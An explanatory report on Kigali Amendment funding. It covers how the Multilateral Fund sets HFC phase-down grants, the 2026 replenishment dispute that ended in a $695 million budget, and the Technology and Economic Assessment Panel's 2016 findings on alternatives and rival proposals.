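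That choice can greatly affect how much funding a country can seek, because the HCFC allowance can put its official baseline well above its actual HFC use. For Brazil, EIA gives a baseline of 72.9 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent and average HFC consumption of 53.5 million tonnes in 2020–2022. If the Committee used the baseline rather than actual consumption as Brazil's starting point, the country could seek funding for 19.4 million more tonnes.

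Deductions for servicing grants are also hard to calculate. A training course for technicians reduces leaks across thousands of machines, so nobody can tell exactly which gas the money eliminated. At $5.10 per kilogram, a $510,000 grant corresponds to 100 tonnes, but that is 143,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent if the gas is HFC-134a and about 209,000 if it is the air-conditioning blend. In December 2024 the Committee left open how to calculate these deductions for the larger countries, and its May 2025 decision covered only the starting point. Countries that use small amounts of HFCs, and only for servicing, have no starting point because they receive the fixed sums.

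The Committee did close one gap in May 2025. Some foam factories buy polyol, a liquid ingredient, with the HFC already mixed in. A country that had not counted this HFC as consumption had no recorded tonnes for which to claim funding. The Committee decided to fund the removal of this HFC separately, based on average imports in 2022–2024, provided that the government presents a plan to end the practice completely.

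### Approving plans before the rules were ready

A developing country's Kigali implementation plan covers its HFC limits in stages. The Committee approved 24 of these plans in 2023, worth $53.6 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. Cameroon's plan aims for a 30 per cent reduction by 2030. The Committee had no thresholds for HFC factories yet, so it judged manufacturing projects individually and relied on the servicing rates it had just agreed.

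The Committee approved Colombia's plan, for example, at the same December 2024 meeting that produced the guidelines. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Decision 95/61* (2024), Colombia committed to cutting its HFC consumption to 18.3 per cent below its baseline by 2029, compared with the 10 per cent that the Amendment requires. The budget is $5,043,086. About $4.27 million is for work led by UNDP, $369,000 for work by the German government and $50,000 for UNEP. The remaining $353,000, or 7 per cent, covers the agencies' support costs. The first instalment was 60 per cent of the total.

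The main industrial project is for 27 firms that make stand-alone commercial refrigeration equipment, such as shop display fridges. By July 2028, Colombia will issue a ban on making or importing HFC versions, to take effect a year later. The ban protects the firms that convert, because competitors can't undercut them with cheaper HFC models. It also makes it difficult for the country to return to HFCs once the funding ends.

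One firm, Weston, agreed to make some units that use carbon dioxide as the refrigerant. If these units replace less than 5 tonnes of HFCs, Weston must repay $19.01 plus agency costs for every kilogram of the shortfall, up to about $95,000 before those costs. The plan also includes projects with equipment users, and UNDP will report how much gas these projects eliminate and how much energy they save. Colombia may address supermarket refrigeration, which contractors assemble on site, in the second stage.

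Much of the decision covers matters for which the Committee did not yet have rules. Colombia agreed to set its starting point once the Committee had issued guidance, after which the Committee would work out how much to deduct for the projects in the plan. The Committee noted that the price for the refrigeration firms set no precedent. It also left Colombia's yearly limits open to revision at the second instalment, because it was unclear whether consumption in the baseline years reflected the market's normal needs.

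This method let projects start while the argument over the account continued. However, a country risked finding out later that its first projects had used more of its entitlement than expected. The final guidelines reduced that risk, but the countries with an account won't know its size until 2029 at the earliest.

By October 2026 the Committee had approved first-stage plans in 91 countries, with total funding of $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million per country, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Multilateral Fund's *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling* gives a larger total because it also counts preparation, energy efficiency, projects with equipment users and the management of old gas. The Fund still finances the earlier HCFC programme. In 2025 it approved $57.8 million for HCFC projects and $52.6 million for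 HFC projects (Multilateral Fund, 2025).

### Targets above current use

Most of the approved plans allow HFC use to grow. Of the 84 plans EIA counted before the Committee's mid-2026 meeting, 69 had a 2029 limit above the country's average consumption in 2020–2022. The HCFC allowance in the baseline makes this possible. Brazil's proposed limit for 2029 was 10 per cent below its baseline, as the Amendment requires, but 23 per cent above its 2020–2022 average and 50 per cent above its 2024 consumption. Uganda's baseline contains only a small HCFC share, so the same 10 per cent cut brings its consumption 2 per cent below its 2020–2022 average.

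EIA wants the Committee to base limits on actual use, with room only for growth that a country can justify. But countries don't always use all that their limits allow. Brazil's consumption fell by 18 per cent between 2020–2022 and 2024, and Thailand's by 24 per cent, although both had room to increase it. The parties, not the Committee, chose the baseline formula in 2016, and a country that keeps to the resulting limit is complying with the treaty. The Committee can still reward countries that go further, as it did with Colombia. Thailand offered a 20 per cent cut from its baseline in 2026, but that level was still 10 per cent above its 2020–2022 average.

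The loose limits make it hard to say how much warming the plans prevent. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* reports that Elizabeth Maruma Mrema, UNEP's deputy head, said in November 2026 that they were helping to avoid more than 78 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Any such figure depends on an estimate of what countries would have used without a plan. One scenario before the Committee in mid-2026 assumed that HFCs would replace the HCFC allowance in a country's HFC baseline, and that allowance is 65 per cent of the country's old HCFC baseline. EIA objected that the first group of developing countries had used only 41 per cent on average in 2020–2022, so the method would exaggerate the growth that the plans prevent.

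UNIDO, which runs part of Brazil's plan, said in a statement on Zawya that companies there were going beyond what their grants require by converting whole product lines and paying for additional conversions themselves. UNIDO presents this as proof that the Fund's projects encourage private investment. It could equally mean that some of these companies would have converted without a grant, which is an old objection to paying incremental costs.

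### Energy efficiency and unwanted gas

An air conditioner also warms the climate through the electricity it uses, and a factory that is changing its refrigerant can redesign the whole machine. Under the Fund's normal rules, the owner pays for product upgrades. The Committee therefore had to create separate funding for efficiency, a subject it has discussed since its 82nd meeting.

The Fund's support for energy efficiency started with the smallest countries, which could get extra money in their HCFC plans for technician certification and public information on efficiency standards. Decision 91/65 then created a $20 million funding window for pilot projects in manufacturing, installation and servicing, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Multilateral Fund and energy efficiency*. Governments that applied had to make commitments on standards, coordination and reporting. In December 2024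 the Fund's Executive Committee kept the window open for servicing projects until its 100th meeting. It also agreed conditions, for an initial three years, for funding factories that make compressors, heat exchangers and heat pumps.

At the same meeting it set aside another $40 million for two projects that will make loans instead of grants. National financial institutions will lend the money to users of cooling equipment and can relend the repayments. After eight years the money goes back to the Fund. By May 2025 the Committee had paid for the preparation of four proposals and planned to choose up to two. Loans suit efficiency better than chemical conversion because borrowers can repay them from what they save on electricity.

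Because of the cut-off dates, a factory too new for a conversion grant could also miss out on efficiency funding. In May 2025 the Committee agreed to consider some of these cases individually. The firm must have built its HFC capacity before 2023 and paid, or promised to pay, for its own conversion. The government must also show that the industry can't meet higher efficiency standards without help.

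Work on disposal has moved more slowly. When the Committee reported to the parties in August 2025, it still planned to discuss paragraph 24 at its next meeting, as part of a wider review of how countries manage refrigerants from first use to destruction. By October 2026 the Fund was helping 127 developing countries make inventories of used and unwanted gases and plan how to collect, transport and dispose of them.

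## How the Fund's budget is set

The Multilateral Fund pays for all its grants and loans from one budget, which the parties set every three years in a decision called a replenishment. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029. That is 28 per cent less than the budget for 2024–2026 and a little over half the lowest estimate of what developing countries would need.

Setting the budget takes about a year. A Meeting of the Parties writes the terms of reference for a study, and the Panel appoints a task force of its own members and outside experts to estimate the cost. In the middle of the following year, the parties discuss the estimate in the Open-ended Working Group, which prepares their decisions, and ask for more calculations. They negotiate the budget at the next Meeting of the Parties, and it can fall outside the task force's range, as it did in 2026.

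No donor pays more than 22 per cent of the new contributions, whatever its share under the UN's scale of assessments. The largest donor therefore owes at most $79.2 million of the $360 million in new contributions for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026) describes a mechanism, introduced at the 11th Meeting of the Parties, that lets donors pay in their own currencies at an average exchange rate fixed for the period. This makes payment easier, but the Fund receives fewer dollars if those currencies fall.

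### What the parties asked the task force to do

The parties adopted the terms of reference for 2027–2029 in Nairobi in November 2025. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) contains the text. The terms required the task force to use a "compliance-based methodology", which means working out what it would cost countries to stay within their limits. The task force could consult the Fund's business plan but had to work independently of it, so that the result would not simply repeat the projects the Fund already expected to approve.

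The parties also asked for cost figures from past projects, as well as the thresholds in the Committee's guidelines. Thresholds are ceilings, so an estimate that prices every kilogram at the threshold is close to the maximum cost. The parties also wanted provisional figures for 2030–2032 and 2033–2035, and an appendix with the full calculations.

### How the task force built its estimate

The task force published its report in May 2026. Its totals, in millions of US dollars, have three components.

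| Component | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| HCFC phase-out | 451 | 573 |
| HFC phase-down | 702–781 | 970–1,053 |
| Standing costs | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282–1,361 | 1,672–1,755 |

The standing costs, which are the same in every scenario, cover national ozone units, UNEP's help with compliance, the core staff of the other implementing agencies, and the Fund's own secretariat and meetings.

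For HCFCs, the main uncertainty was the cost of converting the remaining factories in 15 larger countries, including China. The low figure uses average past costs and the high figure uses the thresholds. The task force assigned 90 per cent of the remaining cost to 2027–2029 and left the rest for final instalments in 2030. Both figures include $23.5 million for closing HCFC production in China.

The HFC figure covers new Kigali implementation plans, instalments the Fund has already promised under approved plans, and the cost of preparing plans and checking consumption. It also includes energy efficiency, pilot projects to monitor gases in the atmosphere, and the destruction of HFC-23. Few plans had been running long enough to provide data on past costs, so the task force applied the thresholds for first-stage plans to both stages. Its higher HFC scenario allows for the larger grants that small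 firms can claim.

The task force calculated the HFC cost for 2027 to 2035 and offered two ways to spread it. One schedule puts more of the money into 2027–2029, and the other builds up gradually. Both give about $2.3 billion over the nine years for cutting HFC consumption, excluding the extra allowance for small firms. The choice of schedule accounts for $268 million, or more than half, of the $473 million difference between the lowest and highest totals in the table.

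The task force assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would join by 2029, which raised its estimate. One of its co-chairs later conceded that this might be too optimistic. The task force also lowered the estimate by deducting 15 per cent from factory costs for foreign ownership and leaving out the cost of project management offices. Reversing those two choices could raise the total by around 15 per cent.

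The most disputed assumption was that countries would cut from their official baselines. Suppose a country has a baseline of 100,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent but uses only 75,000. The first required cut, of 10 per cent, lowers its limit to 90,000 tonnes, so it can comply without reducing its use. The task force would still count the cost of cutting 10,000 tonnes. It treated the HCFC allowance in each baseline as gas used for servicing equipment and priced it at the servicing rate.

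### The July dispute

At the working group's meeting in Bangkok in July 2026, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States asked for estimates based on actual consumption instead of the maximum that countries may use. They also wanted the task force to compare the amounts it was requesting with how much of its money the Fund had used in the past. The United States called the scenarios "maximalist", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). Australia and the United States argued that the 2024–2026 budget had far exceeded developing countries' needs, and New Zealand complained that overestimates cause a lot of money to be carried over into the next period.

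China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye wanted the budget to match the need the Panel had identified. Others thought the estimate was too low. Armenia, Bahrain, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia wanted the budget to cover every aspect of compliance, including digital tools and managing old refrigerants, which the task force had discussed but not priced. Cuba argued that small countries have higher fixed costs. The task force agreed that fixed costs and training would take up most of the money for these countries and leave too little for other work.

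Donors had a good case on baselines, since a country that already uses less than its limit doesn't need a grant to reach it. But according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), the task force had understood the instruction to use a compliance model to mean cuts from the baseline, and it asked the parties for guidance on how to do it differently. Growth also matters, because a country with rising demand for air conditioning may use up the room under its limit within a few years, and it is cheaper to help it avoid new HFC factories than to convert them later.

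Past spending is a weaker guide for HFCs than for HCFCs because the Executive Committee had no agreed thresholds for HFC factories until December 2024. The United States suggested using HCFC project costs to fill the gap. The task force had considered and dropped this idea because the limited data available showed that HFC conversions could cost more, depending on the technology.

The parties also disagreed about how to estimate funding for China, the largest consumer. The official record includes a suggestion that the task force estimate the largest consumer's funding separately, using the grants it had received in recent years. China opposed special methods for individual countries.

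A smaller group negotiated the requests for a supplementary report from Monday evening to Friday. The Ozone Secretariat (2026) posted six versions of the text in the last three days. Several countries refused to base the funding requirement on "latest consumption". The final text included requests for the task force to test other assumptions about baselines, the timing of plans and how money is divided between countries of different sizes. It also included requests for cost data and average funding levels from the past six years, and for an upper estimate of a possible new fund for managing refrigerants, which the Committee will consider in June 2027.

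### Why the estimate fell

By November the range was $1.230–1.692 billion, about 4 per cent lower at each end. This range almost certainly comes from the Panel, as allAfrica reports, although KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) attributes it to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the campaign group that criticised the loose HFC limits. The allAfrica article also gives $1.1–1.3 billion for 2030–2032 and $600–700 million for 2033–2035, the two later periods that the parties had told the Panel to cover. With standing costs unchanged, the May report's HCFC and HFC figures give roughly the same amounts, $1.09–1.31 billion and $616–729 million.

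The July requests may explain why the range fell. Past costs are usually below the thresholds, so using more of them lowers the estimate. The task force also had to account for the Committee's 98th meeting, which approved $111.3 million of activities from the 2024–2026 budget. That probably left less to pay for afterwards. The upper end fell even though the possible new fund for managing refrigerants would have raised it, so the reductions must have been larger than that increase.

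A 4 per cent fall is probably too small to reflect a switch from baselines to actual consumption. That switch would have removed much of the cost of first-stage cuts in countries such as Brazil, whose proposed limit for 2029 is well above its recent use. The parties therefore went to Kigali without resolving their main disagreement about the method.

### The November settlement

The Meeting of the Parties was due to end on Friday 6 November, but negotiations ran into early Saturday. The Ozone Secretariat announced a $695 million package, made up of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over. The table compares this package with those for the three previous periods, in millions of US dollars. The figures for the earlier periods come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

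| Period | New contributions | Carried over | Interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 34 | 6 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | – | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 428.7 | 10.7 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | – | 695 |

The new budget is the second largest in the Fund's history, before adjusting for inflation. But new contributions fell by almost a third from the previous period and are the smallest since 1991–1993, when the Fund started with $240 million.

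The $965 million budget for 2024–2026 was unusually high. The parties had earlier held back $246 million due in 2018–2020 for use after 2023, and this money probably made up more than half of the carry-over into 2024–2026. Without it, the budget would have been $719 million, close to the new total.

Recent spending supports the donors' view that the Fund had more money than it could use. In 2025 the Fund approved a total of $110.4 million for HCFC and HFC projects. Three years at that rate, plus the $129 million in standing costs, would total about $460 million and leave $235 million of the new budget unspent.

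But 2025 was the first full year with agreed thresholds for HFC factories, so funding that year probably understates demand. The 98th meeting approved about as much as the two programmes received in all of 2025. Two meetings a year with approvals of that size would use $668 million over three years, nearly the whole budget.

Unspent money also can't explain all of the cut, because new contributions fell even though less money was carried over than before. With $335 million carried over, donors would have had to add $630 million to keep the budget at $965 million, but they added $360 million. They may have thought that developing countries needed less, or they may have had less to give. Before the settlement, allAfrica reported concerns that pressure on national and international budgets would make it harder to agree on a large package.

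Some of the carry-over may also not be available to spend, because the Panel defines it to include anticipated contributions from the previous period, which donors may not have paid yet.

Recipients may be short of money because $695 million is $535 million below the low end of the revised estimate. A shortage would be more pressing because developing countries must cut HCFCs by 97.5 per cent from their baselines by 2030. If the Fund paid the low estimate from May for HCFCs and the standing costs, it would have $115 million left for HFCs over three years, less than the $157.8 million it would spend at the 2025 rate of $52.6 million a year.

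The shortage is likely to be smaller than the full gap, because the estimate includes cuts that many countries have already made. The estimate also depends heavily on plans that countries have yet to submit. The 91 first-stage plans approved by October 2026 cost $174.5 million, about a quarter of the lowest HFC estimate, and the Fund had already paid some of that. EIA, which wants faster cuts in HFCs, recommended a budget comparable to the previous $965 million, according to KT Press. The new budget is $270 million below that figure.

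The Ozone Secretariat describes the settlement as "continued and adequate support", but the Secretariat works for the governments that negotiated it. Any funding shortage would affect countries unequally. Brazil could stay under its 2029 limit even if its grants arrived late, while Uganda has to cut its use because its limit is below recent levels. Small countries have little money left after paying for training and fixed costs, and factory owners waiting for a grant may keep using HFCs longer.

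The next replenishment could be harder. The Panel estimates that the Fund will need $1.1–1.3 billion for 2030–2032, and the parties can spend the carry-over only once. If the Fund uses its whole budget by the end of 2029, donors would have to contribute at least three times as much as they did in 2026 to meet that estimate.

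## What the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel contributed

Governments give the Panel many tasks besides estimating the Fund's budget. From 2009 they repeatedly asked it whether industry could manage without HFCs, how quickly and at what cost. When they met in Kigali in October 2016, they had its estimates for four rival versions of the amendment. Some of the Panel's findings shaped the text they adopted, but they settled most of the dates by bargaining.

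### Experts, committees and questions

In March 2016 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) had 18 members from 13 countries. Five technical options committees did much of the detailed work, covering refrigeration and air conditioning, foams, halons (used to fight fires), medical and chemical uses, and methyl bromide, a pesticide. Governments nominate experts and the parties appoint them for fixed terms. In 2016, for example, Brazil nominated a member of the foams committee to become co-chair of that committee, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Twenty-Eighth* (2016). The Panel publishes a list of the skills it needs so that governments know what kind of expert to nominate.

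The parties put their questions to the Panel in formal decisions. The Panel usually handles large questions as it does the budget estimate, with a task force and a draft that governments can comment on. TEAP's *Decision XXVII/4 Task Force Report* (2016) lists 28 members, five of them outside experts. Nine of the 28 came from developing countries.

The Panel does not recommend policy. In 2016, for instance, it called the line between a "high" and a "low" global warming potential a non-technical choice, because it depends on what people will accept in a particular use. Its advice on exemptions comes closer to a recommendation. That year South Africa asked for 13 tonnes of methyl bromide to fumigate mills, and the methyl bromide committee recommended 4.1 tonnes, which it judged enough to treat each mill once a year with 40 per cent extra for contingencies. The parties then decided whether to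 allow it.

### Industry members and conflicts of interest

Many panel members work for or advise companies that make cooling equipment. The refrigeration committee includes a product manager at Johnson Controls, a large equipment manufacturer. Such members could exaggerate the difficulty of a change those companies don't want, or favour technologies the companies sell.

The parties adopted conflict-of-interest guidelines in 2012, in decision XXIV/8. The Ozone Secretariat's *Refrigeration TOC Members* contains declarations signed under these guidelines. Each member lists patents and other proprietary interests, shares, jobs and consultancies, advice to governments and paid research, as well as the interests of their partner and dependants. Members renew the declaration every year and report any important change within 30 days. They may refuse to disclose something, but must then stay out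 of all discussions and decisions on the topics concerned.

These rules rely mainly on disclosure. One Indian committee member advises the air-conditioner maker Blue Star and owns shares in it and in a competitor, Voltas. He declared that these minority holdings don't influence decisions. Most of the members whose declarations mention pay are unpaid volunteers, and UNEP usually covers their travel. But two industry associations jointly reimburse the travel of one of the refrigeration committee's four co-chairs, who spent nearly 40 years in the industry.

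Conflicts of interest can also involve the Fund. Two of the four co-chairs worked on the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's 2026 estimate of the Fund's needs, and both list the Fund or its secretariat among their consulting clients. That doesn't show that the estimate was too high. People who know what it costs to convert a factory have often been hired by the Fund to advise on it.

The main argument for having industry members on the panel is that they know what companies can build. A gas that performs well in theory may need a new compressor, a larger heat exchanger or safety equipment that a small workshop can't afford, and published data on these requirements are often poor. Industry members' interests also differ, since a company that sells a new synthetic gas competes with one that sells equipment for propane or carbon dioxide.

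Chemical companies would not have welcomed some of the experts' conclusions. Peixoto, Kuijpers and colleagues, in *Potential Impacts of the Montreal Protocol Kigali Amendment*, warned that equipment makers and service technicians could not cope with the large number of new gas blends. Three of the four authors had served on the Panel. But they were academics and consultants, so their independence is little evidence about members whose employers have a direct stake. Disclosure also can't correct an assumption that most members share, such as that customers will never accept a flammable gas.

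### Agreeing to study what they could not agree to limit

The Panel's HFC work began with the problem of replacing HCFCs. In 2009, the parties asked in decision XXI/9 for an assessment of alternatives to HCFCs, including those with a low warming effect. The first proposal to control HFCs came the same year, but the parties did not accept it.

The parties kept commissioning studies while the amendment stalled. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they failed to agree on the amendment proposals in 2012 and 2013, but in 2013 they adopted a decision on a Panel report about alternatives. Governments that opposed limits on HFCs could still accept a request for information, and the evidence continued to build up.

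Decision XXVI/9, from November 2014, set the criteria for judging alternatives. The Panel had to consider whether an alternative was on the market, technically proven, environmentally sound, cost-effective, safe to use in crowded cities and easy to service. A task force reported in September 2015, and its work included scenarios for future demand.

In Dubai two months later, the parties agreed to work towards an HFC amendment in 2016, after resolving the difficulties that countries had raised. Decision XXVII/4, adopted at the same meeting, required the Panel to update its findings, pay particular attention to hot climates and extend its scenarios to 2050. The Panel produced three versions of the update, in March, June and September 2016. The first two concentrated on refrigeration and air conditioning. The September version added foams, inhalers and aerosols, and addressed governments' comments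 on how to define a hot country.

### What a delay would cost the climate

For refrigeration and air conditioning, the Panel compared a future without new HFC limits with three in which factories switched to low-warming gases. Its "business as usual" scenario included existing rules in the European Union and United States but nowhere else. In this scenario, demand measured in CO2-equivalent grew by 250 per cent in developed countries and 800 per cent in developing ones between 2015 and 2050. Most of this growth came from air conditioners in buildings.

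In the mitigation scenarios, developing countries began converting their factories in 2020 or 2025 and took six years to finish. Developed countries had finished converting theirs by the year developing countries began. The table shows demand in developing countries, in billions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent, from the Ozone Secretariat's summary of the September report.

| Scenario | Developing countries start converting | Total demand 2020–2030 | Total demand 2020–2040 | Highest year |
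|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No conversion | 16.0 | 42.3 | Still growing |
| MIT-3 | 2020 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 0.82 in 2020 |
| MIT-4 | 2020, but 2025 for air conditioning in buildings | 9.8 | 15.6 | 1.03 in 2023 |
| MIT-5 | 2025 | 12.0 | 18.8 | 1.33 in 2025 |

Starting all conversions five years later would add 8.2 billion tonnes by 2040. Delaying only the conversion of air conditioners for buildings would add 5 billion, about 60 per cent of that. Machines sold before a factory converts need refilling long afterwards, so each extra year of production also adds to later demand for servicing.

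A slow conversion has a similar effect. If conversion started in 2020, total demand from 2020 to 2050 would be 15.8 billion tonnes if factories took six years to convert, 20.5 billion if they took 12 and 27 billion if they took 18. In the 18-year case, demand would rise until 2030 and not return to its 2020 level until 2037. A treaty with an early freeze but slow cuts could therefore lose much of the benefit of starting early.

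These figures were less exact than they look. In Kigali, several governments asked for data by country, since a few countries accounted for a large share of HFC production and use. Lambert Kuijpers, a co-chair of the task force, replied that no such data existed and that even the totals for the two groups of countries were uncertain, according to UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016). Comparisons between scenarios are more reliable than any single total because the scenarios share the same starting data.

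### Where alternatives existed

By September 2016 the Panel had identified low-warming alternatives in most industries, but their readiness varied greatly. Several depended on hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), newer synthetic gases with very low global warming potential.

| Use | State of alternatives in 2016 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Household refrigerators | Isobutane on course for about 75% of new production by 2020 | Some makers staying with HFC-134a |
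| Supermarkets | Carbon dioxide systems spreading worldwide | Lower efficiency in hot weather |
| Air conditioners in buildings | Some makers adopting hydrocarbons or HFC-32 | Flammability and hot climates |
| Cars | An HFO spreading to many new models, mostly in developed countries | Change still far from complete |
| Foams | Hydrocarbons already common | Fire safety in small firms, and the price of HFOs |
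| Inhalers | Dry-powder inhalers for all key classes of asthma drugs | Cost, and some patients who can't use them |
| Aerosols | Flammable propellants dominant in consumer products | Uses that need a non-flammable gas |

Fishing boats were a special problem because about 70 per cent of the world's fleet still used HCFC-22 and Pacific islands depend heavily on fishing. A boat owner could switch to ammonia or carbon dioxide, adapt the refrigeration plant for another gas, use a drop-in substitute or keep the old system running.

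Flammability was the main obstacle in air conditioning. For the common blend of HFC-32 and HFC-125 (warming value about 2,090), TEAP found synthetic substitutes with values between 280 and 740, all mildly flammable. Non-flammable substitutes for HFC-134a had values of 540 to 900, while mildly flammable ones were at 110 or below. Gases that work at higher pressures generally need higher warming values to be non-flammable. Carbon dioxide is an exception, but it needs equipment designed for it.

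The Panel also doubted that a better gas would be found. It listed 80 fluids that companies had proposed or were testing, of which 69 were mixtures. Peixoto and colleagues cite a search that began with a database of 150 million chemicals and screened more than 56,000 small molecules without finding an ideal one. The prospect of a new gas was therefore a weak reason to postpone limits, although prices and equipment could still improve.

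Developing countries had good reason to question how much the list of alternatives would help them. At Kigali, Kuijpers said the task force had left out patent costs because it could not get accurate data. It had also assumed that alternatives would be equally available everywhere, which he acknowledged was unrealistic. Representatives pointed out, and Kuijpers agreed, that cyclopentane, a flammable foam-blowing agent that large firms were adopting, did not suit the small and medium-sized firms that made up most of their industry. He expected HFOs to become cheaper, but they were not yet affordable.

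### Testing air conditioners at 50°C

An air conditioner gets rid of heat by turning its refrigerant from gas to liquid outdoors. This gets harder as the outdoor temperature approaches the refrigerant's critical temperature, above which it can't become a liquid at all. As the outdoor temperature rises, the machine cools less and uses more electricity. Every refrigerant loses efficiency this way, but some lose more than others.

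Air conditioners are normally designed for an outdoor temperature of 35°C, and in some countries they must also work at up to 43°C. Those for very hot places are designed for 46°C and must keep working at up to 52°C. A building there can need up to three times as much cooling as one in a moderate climate. Its air conditioner may need more refrigerant, but safety standards limit how much it can contain if the refrigerant is flammable. A substitute refrigerant that works in Europe may therefore be unusable in the Gulf, even if it is efficient enough.

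The Panel drew on several test programmes. UNEP and UNIDO ran PRAHA from 2013 to 2015 with the national ozone offices of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Manufacturers built prototypes for the new gases, and independent laboratories tested them at 35, 46 and 50°C and required them to run for two hours at 55°C. Some gases were more efficient than expected from theory, and large rooftop units did better than small ones. But the prototypes used compressors not designed for the purpose, and PRAHA concluded that manufacturers would have to redesign the whole machine. Egypt started a similar programme in 2014 with more blends and an additional test at 27°C, and expected results by the end of 2016.

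Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States planned 84 tests on two existing wall-type air conditioners, one made for HCFC-22 and the other for the blend of HFC-32 and HFC-125. Engineers changed only the amount of gas, the length of a small tube that controls its flow, and the lubricant, so the results probably understate what a redesigned machine could do.

Some of the mildly flammable substitutes for HCFC-22 came within 5 per cent of its cooling capacity and about 10 per cent of its efficiency. The two non-flammable ones did worse. Propane was more efficient than HCFC-22 but cooled less. HFC-32, a substitute for the blend, was better than it on both measures, but came out of the compressor 12–21°C hotter, which could shorten the compressor's life. Two other substitutes for the blend, both mildly flammable blends themselves, were more efficient and matched its cooling capacity at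 the hottest temperatures.

Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, concluded that viable replacements existed. Because the United States was sponsoring one of the amendment proposals, hot countries might reasonably have wanted evidence from elsewhere. PRAHA, which worked with those countries' ozone offices, supported the view that low-warming gases could work. An industry programme run by the Air-Conditioning, Heating and Refrigeration Institute also adjusted existing equipment. The Panel saw a way forward in all three sets of results.

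The Panel did not conclude that hot countries could switch immediately. Bringing a refrigerant to market can take up to ten years, and products that use it take longer. Nobody had done a full risk assessment of installing, repairing and scrapping machines with flammable gas in extreme heat. The tests weakened the argument that no substitute could work, but supported the argument that shops in Kuwait or Baghdad had few substitutes to sell.

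### What the rival proposals would cost and save

In July 2016 the parties asked the Panel to assess the climate benefits of the proposed schedules and their cost to the Fund (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision Ex.III/1*). The four formal proposals came from Canada, Mexico and the United States; the European Union; India; and eight island states including Micronesia and the Philippines.

The Panel measured the climate benefit as the reduction in HFC consumption below business as usual up to 2050, in billions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent. This measure is simpler than estimating emissions, but it fits a treaty that limits consumption.

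| Proposal | Freeze for developing countries | Reduction in developing countries | Reduction in developed countries | Cost to the Fund (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American | 2021 | 75.9 | 10.7 | 3,440–5,250 |
| Island states | 2020 | 75.0 | 12.5 | 4,550–6,950 |
| European Union | 2019 | 53.3 | 11.5 | 5,580–8,540 |
| India | 2031 | 26.1 | 10.0 | 9,300–14,220 |

The proposals differed little for developed countries. For developing countries, India's proposal would have cost the Fund almost three times as much as the North American one and achieved about a third of the reduction, making it roughly eight times as expensive per tonne reduced. The Panel based the cost on the factories that would exist in the year of the freeze, so a later freeze meant more factories to convert. India's baseline, 2.4 billion tonnes a year, was also nearly three times the North American one.

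The comparison exaggerates the gap. India and the European Union had left the cuts between the freeze and the final limit for later negotiation. The Panel assumed no such cuts until 2050, which gave both proposals the smallest possible climate benefit and a relatively high cost. The European proposal had the earliest freeze date of the four, yet its estimated benefit was well below that of the North American and island proposals, which had specified their intermediate cuts. The figures support an early freeze and early cuts, but they aren't a fair ranking of what each sponsor would have accepted.

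The costs also left out training, national ozone offices and the preparation of plans. For factories, the Panel used prices per kilogram in line with the Fund's rules for HCFCs, such as $11–15 for air conditioning in buildings and $7–9 for household refrigerators. The Executive Committee's 2024 thresholds fell within the Panel's range for air conditioning but were far above it for household refrigerators. The Committee's usual maximum for servicing in larger countries was below the $6–8 the Panel assumed. The thresholds are only ceilings, but the differences suggest the 2016 totals were rough.

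### Which findings reached the text

The exemption for hot countries has the clearest link to the Panel's work. The Panel had reported that high ambient temperature had no accepted definition, and had compared several ways to define it, such as the number of hours a year above a certain temperature. The parties chose their own test in decision XXVIII/2. A country qualifies if its peak monthly average temperature exceeds 35°C in an average of at least two months a year over ten consecutive years.

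According to Peixoto and colleagues, the exemption covers multi-split air conditioners, split ducted air conditioners and ducted commercial packaged units. It leaves out the simple wall-type machines for which Oak Ridge had found good substitutes. Oak Ridge had only begun testing rooftop units, a common form of packaged air conditioner, in February 2016. The test results may have influenced the list, but safety limits could explain it equally well, since multi-split and ducted systems usually contain more refrigerant. The exemption starts at a country's freeze date and initially lasts four years. The Panel, with outside experts on hot climates, must then assess whether suitable alternatives exist, and the parties decide whether to extend the exemption.

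The later schedule for India, Iran, Pakistan and the Gulf states is separate from the exemption for hot countries, though Peixoto and colleagues describe them as the same measure. The later schedule covers all of a country's HFCs, but only ten countries have it, so most of the 34 that can claim the exemption accepted the earlier freeze. The ten could cite heat as a reason for more time, but heat can't explain why they got it and equally hot countries did not.

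The Panel's findings on delay applied to industries, and its MIT-4 scenario gave extra time only to air conditioning in buildings, but the parties staggered the dates by country. By July 2016 there were already six suggestions for developing countries' baselines and freeze dates, and the Panel estimated the effect of each, assuming that consumption stayed frozen until 2050.

| Who suggested it | Baseline years | Freeze | Reduction to 2050 (billion tonnes CO2-equivalent) |
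|---|---|---|---|
| African and Pacific countries, many Latin American countries, the EU and other developed countries | 2017–2019 | 2021 | 63.2 |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Argentina, Cuba and the English-speaking Caribbean | 2021–2023 | 2025 | 50.9 |
| China and Pakistan | 2019–2025 | 2025–2026 | 50.4 |
| Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 2028 | 41.5 |
| Iran | 2024–2027 | 2029 | 39.7 |
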